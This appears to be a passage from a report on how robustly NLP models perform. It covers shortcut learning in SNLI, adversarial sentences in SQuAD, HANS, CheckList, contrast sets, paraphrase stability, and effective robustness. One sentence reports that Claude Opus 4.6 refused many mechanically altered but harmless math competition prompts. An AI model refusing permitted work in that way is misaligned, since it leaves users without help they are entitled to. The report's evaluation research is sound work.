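A classifier that scores well without the premise shows that a high score is possible without comparing the sentences, but not that a model given both sentences relies on the same clues. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of the three NLI models they tested scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

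They conclude that such models owe most of their success to the easy items. That is arithmetically true but proves little, because two-thirds of the test items are easy, and a model that read every pair carefully would also get two-thirds of its correct answers from them. The 21-point gap is better evidence, and it suggests that the clues help the models. But the 72.7% accuracy on hard items shows that the models do much more than follow the clues, because a model that gave the same answers as the hypothesis-only classifier would have got every hard item wrong.

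Liu and colleagues divided the items more strictly, using phrases that point strongly to one label. These phrases all point to the right label in the easy items and to a wrong one in the hard items.

| Model trained on SNLI | All test items | Easy items | Hard items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InferSent | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ESIM | 87.6% | 97.7% | 68.2% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 98.2% | 71.2% |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% | 98.9% | 75.8% |

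InferSent and ESIM are older networks that were not pretrained the way BERT and RoBERTa were. From the top row to the bottom, accuracy rises by 17 points on the hard items and by less than two on the easy ones. All four models had the same clues available in training, so how much a model relies on a shortcut depends on the model as well as the data.

Some of the remaining gap may come from doubtful labels. In one of the hard items that Liu and colleagues print, the premise describes a bare-chested man squeezing through a toilet seat, and the hypothesis describes a gentleman "with no chest hair". The official label is entailment, and the phrases "no" and "his way" wrongly suggest contradiction and neutral. But "bare-chested" only means shirtless, so a careful reader might well choose neutral. Labels are probably doubtful more often on items where the usual clues fail than on other items.

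A retraining experiment gives firmer evidence that models learn from the clues. Liu and colleagues removed every training item containing a phrase that appeared with one label more than 70% of the time, which left 44% of SNLI. InferSent trained on the remaining items scored 61.5% on the hard items, compared with 56.0% when trained on a random sample of the same size. Its score on the easy items fell from 96.9% to 86.4%.

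### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

A question-answering model can often find the right answer by choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question and taking a phrase of the right type from it, such as a date for a "when" question. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists both methods among the known shortcuts for this task. These shortcuts work well when only one sentence in the passage resembles the question.

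In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to SQuAD passages. In one passage, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. A leading model of the time answered correctly. After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, the model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

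A program generated most of the extra sentences. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", so that the new sentence could not answer the original question. It then chose a false answer of the same type as the real one, "Central Park", and combined the parts into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution". Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

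Jia and Liang tested 16 published models on 1,000 questions, adding a distracting sentence to each passage. They tried up to five versions of the sentence for each question and kept the one that lowered the score most. The models' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, largely because five attempts give more chances for an unrelated mistake. With one randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points, while the models averaged 46.6, a loss of about 29.

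### HANS: sentences that share words but not meaning

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether NLI models label a pair as entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. Their challenge set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, but the hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of the pairs. The table gives the results for a copy of BERT that scored 84% on MultiNLI.

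| Suspected shortcut | Pair on which it fails | BERT when the shortcut is right | BERT when it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| A premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

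Guessing would give 50% in every cell, because HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Three older networks did even worse than BERT on most of the pairs in the last column.

BERT labeled almost every HANS example as entailment, which points to the shortcut. A low score alone could simply mean that the model handles strange new sentences poorly. Crowdworkers also did worse on HANS, scoring 76%, against 92% for the same population on MultiNLI in another study. But they did about equally well on the two labels (75% and 77%), so their mistakes had some other cause. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

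BERT didn't apply one rule throughout. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It scored 39% on pairs like the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor". HANS scores also vary widely between copies of BERT that differ only in the random details of their training.

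McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. MultiNLI contains 2,158 training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise and the premise entails the hypothesis, but only 261 with the same overlap and no entailment. In 133 of those, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks (for example, "I don't care" and "I care"), so a model can handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation. Earlier tests had shown that the same version of BERT can distinguish subjects from objects fairly well, but fine-tuning on MultiNLI rarely required that knowledge.

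When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy hardly changed. The added data had made HANS an in-distribution test. When they left some templates out of the added data in a further experiment, BERT scored 0% on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the first sentence entails the second. The added data still contained many passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, and BERT had apparently learned from them that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

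### CheckList

HANS tests one hypothesis about one task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents a more general method called CheckList, adapted from software testing. The user lists abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes small tests for each. A template like "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces hundreds of test sentences. The table shows tests of Google's commercial sentiment service in November 2019.

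| Type of test | Example | Correct behaviour | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food" | Label it negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | Keep the same label | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame" to a tweet to an airline | Do not become more positive | 34.6% |

The last two types need no labelled data, because the correct result depends only on how the prediction changes.

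Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the movie reviews of SST-2. BERT's benchmark accuracy was 92.7%, but it failed on 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". RoBERTa scored two points higher on the benchmark and failed on only 7.2% of these sentences. Both models also failed on more than 95% of neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", but that test was less fair because SST-2 has no neutral label for them to learn.

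The failures extended beyond sentiment analysis to question answering. A larger BERT model with an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD failed every item with a negated question, such as "Who is not an actor?" after the passage "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor."

CheckList also found faults that ordinary testing had missed. Microsoft's sentiment team already tested its product on public benchmarks and on its own sets for negation and emojis, and added examples whenever customers reported errors. In a five-hour session with CheckList, the team still found many previously unknown bugs. In a separate trial, 18 researchers and engineers each spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those with the full set of tools found an average of 6.2 significant bugs, compared with 2.2 for those who worked without guidance.

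### Contrast sets

Template sentences are artificial, and a model may fail on them partly for that reason. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) start from real test items instead. An expert changes each item just enough to change its correct answer and leaves the rest, including any shortcut, as it was. In one item, the model must put two events in order after reading "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order.

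A contrast set consists of an original item and its edited versions. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten benchmarks and tested a strong model on each. Their group included the creators of most of these datasets. The last column below shows the share of sets on which the model got every version right.

| Task and dataset | Original items | Edited items | Every version right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
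| Sentiment of movie reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions needing arithmetic or sorting (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Order of events (MATRES) | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| What a phrase attaches to (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

(Scores are percentages, except that DROP's first two are F1.)

The last column is lower than the others partly because it requires more than one right answer. Each IMDb review has one edited version. If errors on the two versions were unrelated, the model would get both right in about 79% of pairs, close to the actual 77.8%. In the sentence-structure task in the bottom row, the model must decide which word a phrase belongs to. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". If errors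 were unrelated, the model would get both sentences right in about 30% of such pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. It tended to pick the same attachment in both sentences, whatever followed "with", so it often got one right and the other wrong.

The edited items may have been harder, but that probably doesn't explain all of the losses. On four of the datasets, members of the group answered items that others had edited. They scored 94.3% on the original movie reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so difficulty is unlikely to explain BERT's loss of nearly 10 points there. On another dataset, Quoref, they lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1. DROP, where the model's score fell most, was not among the four, and its editors had deliberately added reasoning steps to some of the questions. Those additions explain only part of the fall, since the model did worse on questions where the editors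 had changed the order of events (F1 47.3) than on the ones with extra steps (67.5).

Experts can make a contrast set fairly quickly. For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items took 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues warn that only failure on a contrast set is informative. It shows that the model has missed something the task requires, while a model that passes may still fail on an edit nobody thought of.

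### How common the failures are

As with GLUE's diagnostic set, a model's failure rate on these tests is a poor guide to how often it fails on ordinary text, because researchers usually build the tests around a weakness they already suspect. For example, BERT's 4% accuracy on one part of HANS doesn't mean it misjudges 96% of examples outside HANS.

Judging roughly from the benchmarks' own data, two of these weaknesses seem to have little effect on scores. The 261 MultiNLI pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut make up about 0.07% of the training set. A test set of 10,000 pairs from the same source would contain about seven, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Negation is much more common, appearing in 18% of SST-2 validation sentences, but BERT labelled 91.5% of those sentences correctly even though it failed badly on CheckList's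 negation templates. Real reviews often contain other words that reveal the writer's opinion.

Gaps like these may do little harm while the input text stays similar to the benchmark's, but they can matter more in some uses. Suppose a company uses an NLI model to check summaries against the original news reports, and a summary says the smaller firm bought the larger one when the larger firm was the buyer. The summary reuses the report's words, so a model that relies on word overlap would approve it, and the company might be using the model to catch this kind of mistake. To find out how often such mistakes occur, the company would have to check a sample of its own summaries.

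### Old failures and newer models

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) objects that researchers cite the failures of old models as if they were facts about current ones. He helped create SNLI and co-authored Gururangan's paper, so he is not opposed to such tests. For example, Jia and Liang tested models that predate BERT, and progress on their test was rapid.

| Model | Original SQuAD | Worst of several added sentences | One random added sentence |
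| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The F1 score in the middle column rose from 39 to 69 in two years. Yet Linzen's 2020 critique of leaderboards cited Jia and Liang to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". The 2017 figures were out of date by then, although XLNet still lost 20 points when a distracting sentence was added.

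Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Such delays are partly unavoidable because careful analysis takes time, but a reader who compares the newest model's successes with an older model's failures gets a distorted picture of both. DeBERTa, for example, scored 96% on the SuperGLUE pronoun task, where BERT had done no better than always giving the same answer, and researchers can often test DeBERTa with the same methods as BERT.

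He also warns about test sets made only of items that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero on them by construction, however good it is, and similar models will also do badly. A careful person would also score zero on a set built from items where they disagreed with the majority. HANS and the contrast sets largely avoid this problem because their creators did not select items by a model's errors. The "hard" NLI items are more exposed to it because Gururangan and colleagues chose items that a simple classifier got wrong, so the absolute scores on them need the same caution.

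Bowman thinks understating what models can do is harmful as well as inaccurate. A company that sees a system working for its own purposes will stop listening to researchers who insist it doesn't work, even when they warn about real harms such as bias.

The best answer to his complaint is to repeat the tests on newer models. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) did this with more than 20 models of different sizes and designs. CheckList tests and contrast sets still exposed significant gaps, and making models larger did not remove them. Some out-of-domain test sets revealed little about robustness, and the usual automated attacks were easy to defeat, so resisting one was weak evidence of robustness.

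Bowman's argument applies to this study too. Its models date from 2023 or earlier, so its results don't show how the leading systems of 2026 would do on the same tests. Those systems may also have learned different shortcuts. A prompted model that was never trained on SNLI can't have learned in training that "nobody" usually indicates contradiction in that dataset, but it could learn this from a few worked examples in its prompt.

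## Reworded questions: whether correct answers are stable

Each benchmark question has one wording, but users ask the same thing in many ways. To test whether a model's answers depend on the wording, researchers rewrite each question without changing its meaning and compare the model's answers across versions. In mathematics problems, they may also replace the names and numbers, which leaves the solution method unchanged. The edits in contrast sets, however, change what the model has to work out.

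Studies that compare average scores or rankings tend to find that results are stable when questions are reworded, while studies that compare answers question by question find much less stability, sometimes in the same data. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly in both the original wording and a new one, but lose ten correct answers and gain ten others. Its average accuracy would stay the same, and so would its rank if other models' scores also held steady, even though the rewording changed the outcome on a fifth of the questions.

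### Rankings and average scores

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. Most of the models were open models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large. GPT-4o mini wrote five new versions of each question, keeping the four answer options and their order the same. Each model always gave its most probable answer, so any change in its answers came from the wording, not random sampling.

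Rewording the questions hardly changed the ranking of the models. On every benchmark, Kendall's τ between the rankings on the original and reworded questions was above 0.9. This statistic is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so at 0.9 about 95% of pairs keep their order. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and most pairs were too far apart for a change of a few points to reverse their order. The result is less reassuring for someone choosing between two models with nearly equal scores.

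Rewording the questions usually lowered accuracy. Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking one of the six wordings at random for every question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original questions than on a typical mixed version, five did about equally well, and one did worse. These counts don't measure how much accuracy the models lost. Each version has about 14,000 MMLU questions, so the random choice of wording probably moves a score by only a few tenths of a point, and even a tiny loss would put a model among the 28.

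The size of the average drop is also uncertain. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy averaged 54% on both the first and the fifth rewording. The published scores on the original questions average 59% if each benchmark counts equally and 55% if each question does. The drop was therefore between about one and five points, depending on the weighting.

The models were less consistent on individual questions. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

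Some models consistently gave wrong answers. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent (−0.51). Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat one answer because the question barely affects their output, but they find it puzzling that the most consistent models are so often wrong. A possible explanation comes from their accuracy figures, where six of the weakest models, from several developers, scored within a point of one another on every benchmark, for example 22% on a science test and 27% on another. These models probably chose the same option number for every question, which gives perfect consistency and an accuracy close to guessing.

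### Right answers lost and gained

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looked more closely at individual questions and let the models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. They tested 13 models on samples from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and GSM8K and MATH-500 (mathematics problems). The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, two Llama models, Qwen-2.5 7B, and six Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

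A study like this depends on its rewordings keeping the original meaning, since a model should give a different answer to a different question. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new versions, following hints such as reordering the clauses or using a casual tone. The researchers then filtered them in several steps:

- They discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, counting against the shorter of the two texts.
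- GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two versions had the same meaning and could replace each other.
- A natural language inference model had to find that each version entailed the other.

Such inference models can wrongly judge that one sentence follows from another because the two share words, as HANS showed with BERT, so the last filter could miss a rewording that reversed who did what to whom. Five people therefore checked about 1,250 pairs by hand. They agreed with the filters on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

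Average accuracy over all wordings was usually within five points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Faghih and colleagues also compared the most common result across all wordings of a question with the result for the original. The table shows this comparison for five cases. Its last two columns are percentages of all questions, calculated from the published rates.

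| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common result | Right answers lost | Right answers gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 93.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 75.1 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 16.9 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9 | 54.3 | 14.0 | 9.3 |

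GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA moved by only a tenth of a point because its losses and gains, about 45 questions each, cancelled out.

The study's headline figure is that the result changed on up to 23% of questions. That figure comes from the smallest model in the table, whose correctness changed on 23.3% of only 129 MATH-500 questions. The result for Qwen-3 1.7B changed on 23.1% of TruthfulQA questions, but the two factual benchmarks count declining to answer as a third result, "not attempted". About half of the model's changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, so its correctness changed on only 11.4% of the questions. For GPT-4.1, correctness changed on 3% to 9% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

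Declining to answer can also make a weak model look stable. Llama-3.1 8B had one of the lowest rates of change on SimpleQA, 2.6%, because it declined to answer 96% of the original questions.

### Accuracy over every wording and over any wording

Faghih and colleagues use two further measures of how much a model's success depends on the wording. Accuracy over all wordings is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every version, including the original. Accuracy over any wording is the share that it answers correctly in at least one version.

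| Model and benchmark | Original wording | All wordings | Any wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 7.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 44.1 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8 | 69.8 | 87.6 |

GPT-4.1 answered about three-quarters of TruthfulQA's questions correctly as written, but fewer than three-fifths correctly in every wording. Each added wording gives a model another chance to fail or succeed, so the share of questions it answers correctly in every wording can only fall, while the share it answers correctly in at least one can only rise. These figures are therefore useful for comparing models on the same set of rewordings, but they aren't fixed properties of a model.

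Faghih and colleagues interpret the share of questions a model answers correctly under at least one wording as an estimate of what it knows but cannot reliably retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess correctly when it has to write the answer itself. This argument is stronger for SimpleQA, where the answer might be one name among thousands, than for TruthfulQA, where a model may be choosing between a popular myth and its denial.

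The mathematics results are less reliable than the factual ones, partly because faulty rewordings are a bigger problem for them. On GSM8K, each question had about 8.4 new versions, and the human checkers disagreed with the filters on 7.6% of pairs. If such faults were spread evenly, about half of the questions would have at least one bad version, and a model that failed that version would lose credit for the question under the all-wordings measure. The paper's tables also give two different scores for GPT-4.1 on this measure for GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%.

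The researchers repeated the GSM8K comparison, keeping only the rewordings that GPT-5 also judged equivalent. The share of questions whose result changed fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. They conclude that their findings don't depend on the filter. That is true for the weaker models, but faulty rewordings probably account for a third to a half of the strongest models' apparent instability on these problems.

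Letting a model reason at length before answering helped on some tasks. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, reasoning raised accuracy from 47% to 73% and cut the share of changed results from 15.7% to 8.0%. On SimpleQA, that share rose from 16.3% to 20.2%. A plausible reason for the difference is that reasoning can correct a hasty answer but cannot supply a fact the model never learned, though the sets of scored questions also differ somewhat with and without reasoning. Lunardi and colleagues had models write out five separate chains of reasoning and take a majority vote. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, and consistency fell by about 7%.

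As a remedy, Faghih and colleagues also had the model reword the question several times before answering. On a sample of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but mostly by making them answer more often. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% to 41.8% correct with almost no increase in wrong answers, so the method may be more useful for stronger models.

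### Changing the numbers in one problem

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) made this type of test well known for mathematics. Its problems come from GSM8K, turned into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and some versions add an irrelevant clause. Faghih and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such small changes can make scores vary widely. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, object that it does not conclusively show that strong models break down on simple problems, because models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B performed well despite the changes.

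The researchers tested a much simpler puzzle. It gives the number of brothers and sisters Alice has, then asks, "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is the number of sisters plus one, because Alice is also her brother's sister. They wrote four versions that differed only in the numbers, none of them above seven, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times. Repetition matters because these models can give different answers to the same prompt.

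GPT-4 solved one version nearly every time and another almost never. Its average over all versions and several prompt styles was 48%, so a reader who saw only the average might think it got each version right about half the time. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%. Most other conventional models (those that do not reason at length before answering) scored below 40%, and some never answered correctly.

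To check whether the models couldn't handle family relations or addition, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family but asked how many girls there were in total. The correct number was the same as before, but the models did well and the large swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. The difficulty was therefore in working out that Alice is one of her brother's sisters, which the models did for some numbers and not for others.

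A wrong method can also produce the right number by accident. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, for example, a model that repeats the number of brothers gives the correct answer, three. The researchers read the low-scoring models' answers and corrected for such accidents. When the better models answered correctly, their reasoning was usually correct too.

Reasoning models did better but still varied. Some came out after the original puzzle was public, so the researchers tested them on a version about male and female friends, with six sets of numbers. The table compares average accuracy on this puzzle with accuracy on MATH-500.

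| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The last two are existing models that DeepSeek trained further on worked solutions from its own reasoning models. Their MATH-500 scores are nearly the same, but their accuracy on the puzzle differs by more than 50 points. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still changed sharply depending on the numbers in the puzzle. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly and averaged above 70% on the friends puzzle and two harder ones. The largest conventional models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, averaged below 20% on the same three puzzles.

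These results show that a model can fail on an easy problem after solving much harder ones, and that its success can depend on numbers that don't change the method. They don't show how common such problems are. All the puzzles have a similar structure, and Nezhurina and colleagues call this lack of variety a key limitation. Contamination could also affect the comparison in either direction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the original puzzle, solved all four versions but did badly on a close variant that was not yet public.

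### Whether high scores bring consistency

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that instability mostly disappears once a model has mastered a task. They tested nine open models, including gpt-oss-120b, Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Maverick and phi-4, on 100 items from each of six datasets. The easiest was the movie-review dataset IMDB, and the hardest was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

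Each model answered every item under 24 configurations, which combined two prompt wordings, two or four worked examples, three levels of random noise (including zero) and two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. An item counted as consistent only if all 24 answers were the same. Across the 54 pairs of model and dataset, accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each extra point of accuracy was associated with about 1.05 extra points of consistency.

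High accuracy makes agreement across configurations more likely by chance alone, so the researchers calculated a baseline. If a model gets each configuration right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all 24 right with probability p²⁴.

| Accuracy | Chance that 24 independent answers are all correct |
| --- | --- |
| 97% | 48% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 92% | 14% |
| 80% | 0.5% |

On IMDB, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and were consistent on 81% to 94% of reviews, far above this baseline. But the baseline assumes that errors are independent, which is unrealistic because some items are harder than others. A model with 97% accuracy that always failed on the same three reviews out of 100 would answer the other 97 correctly every time. Exceeding the baseline shows that a model's errors cluster on particular items, as one would expect of any model that has learned something about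 the task. It doesn't show that the configuration makes no difference, since even on IMDB, 6 to 19 of every 100 reviews got more than one answer.

The strong correlation comes largely from comparing easy datasets with hard ones. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, so any measure that is high on easy tasks and low on hard ones will follow accuracy closely. The easiest two datasets also have only two answer options, which makes consistent answers more likely. Within a single dataset, accuracy predicted consistency less well. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both about 94% accurate, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the items and the smaller one on 56%. Llama 4 Scout was only 88% accurate but was consistent on about 75%.

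Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that very high performance on a user's own evaluation supports a model's readiness for safe use, and that researchers may need to spend less effort on measuring robustness separately. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that models answer more consistently on tasks they find easy. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern: GPT-4.1's result changed on about 3% of GSM8K questions and 14% of SimpleQA questions. The results of Nezhurina and colleagues do not contradict this pattern, because a high score on MATH-500 measures mastery of those problems and their puzzle is a different task. But this difference also limits the conclusion, since a model may fail on users' problems that look easier than the benchmark's.

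Several features of the experiment make it uncertain what the results imply about readiness. All six datasets are classification tasks, in which the model picks from a short list of labels, so the results may not extend to summaries, advice or computer code. Closed commercial models were too expensive to include. With 100 items per dataset, a consistency of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The configurations included only two wordings, which differed in the instructions around the questions but not in the questions themselves. Some of the disagreements may have come from randomness in how the models sample words.

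The measure also counts a wrong answer as consistent if the model repeats it 24 times. In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, some weak models seem to have picked the same option every time. None of the nine models here was that weak, so repeated wrong answers probably had little effect on the overall trend. They matter more in deployment, because if a model makes the same mistake in every wording, rewording the question won't alert users to it.

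### Models released in 2026

There is less evidence about newer systems, and most of it comes from different kinds of test. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. One change reversed the order of the words, for example, and another interleaved two problems word by word. The prompts included the rule for recovering the original text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the altered prompts, so its lower score doesn't show whether it could have solved them. Among the open models tested, all from 2025, accuracy fell by up to 54% on average across the changes.

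These changes are much stranger than anything a user is likely to type. A model has to decode the text before doing the mathematics, so a failure could come from either step. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it reached the length limit, and decoding uses some of that length. The good results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore more informative than the poor results for the open models. A model that can solve a problem with its words in reverse order is unlikely to fail on an ordinary paraphrase of it.

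A small test with ordinary paraphrases had a similar result. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ten moral scenarios, each worded two ways. Every model reached the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs, with or without extended reasoning. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 20 points, and moral verdicts have no agreed right answer.

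Experts who edit a question to mislead a model can lower its accuracy more than automated paraphrasing does. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes edits that keep a competition problem's answer the same but exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. On one problem, such edits cut the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, from 70% to 20%. One problem is not enough to estimate how often this would happen, but it shows that a model whose answers are stable under ordinary paraphrases can still fail on edits meant to mislead it.

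## Comparisons of many models: whether higher scores go with robustness

Researchers need to compare many models to learn whether those with higher benchmark scores lose less on unfamiliar data. They run each model on the same two test sets and draw a scatter plot with one dot per model, with the in-distribution (ID) score on the horizontal axis and the out-of-distribution (OOD) score on the vertical axis. A model on the diagonal scores equally well on both tests, and a model below it scores worse on the unfamiliar data. The more closely the dots follow a rising line, the better a model's ID score predicts its OOD score.

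### Rescaling the scores and measuring effective robustness

Scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line on an ordinary scale can describe the relation only over a limited range. Equal steps also differ in difficulty. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them. Researchers therefore usually convert accuracies to logits before fitting a line. The logit of an accuracy x is ln(x/(1 − x)), the log of the odds of a right answer. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about 18 times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. Some studies instead use the probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution and has much the same effect.

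Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy. The measure comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which fits the line only to "standard" models, those with no special robustness technique and no training data beyond the benchmark's own. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives the formula, which in this report's terms is:

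effective robustness = OOD accuracy − logit⁻¹(β₁ × logit(ID accuracy) + β₀)

Here β₁ is the slope of the line, β₀ is its intercept, and logit⁻¹ turns a logit back into an accuracy.

In an invented example, the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.10, which is −ln 3. A standard model's odds of being right on the unfamiliar data are then a third of its odds on the familiar data.

| Model | ID accuracy | ID odds | Predicted OOD odds | Predicted OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
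| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 75% | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Q | 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 82% | +7 points |
| R | 96% | 24 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 87% | −2 points |

Model R has the highest OOD accuracy and the lowest effective robustness. It is the best choice for someone who only wants right answers on the unfamiliar data. Effective robustness is useful for finding out whether something about a model, such as its training method, helped on that data by more than its ID score would suggest.

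The drop in points alone is a misleading measure of robustness because the line predicts smaller drops at higher ID accuracy. P lost 25 points, as predicted for its ID accuracy of 75%, while R lost 9, which is 2 more than predicted for its 96%. Comparing only the drops would make R look far more robust than P. The same effect explains why rescaling lowered the slope for Amazon reviews in the SQuAD replication.

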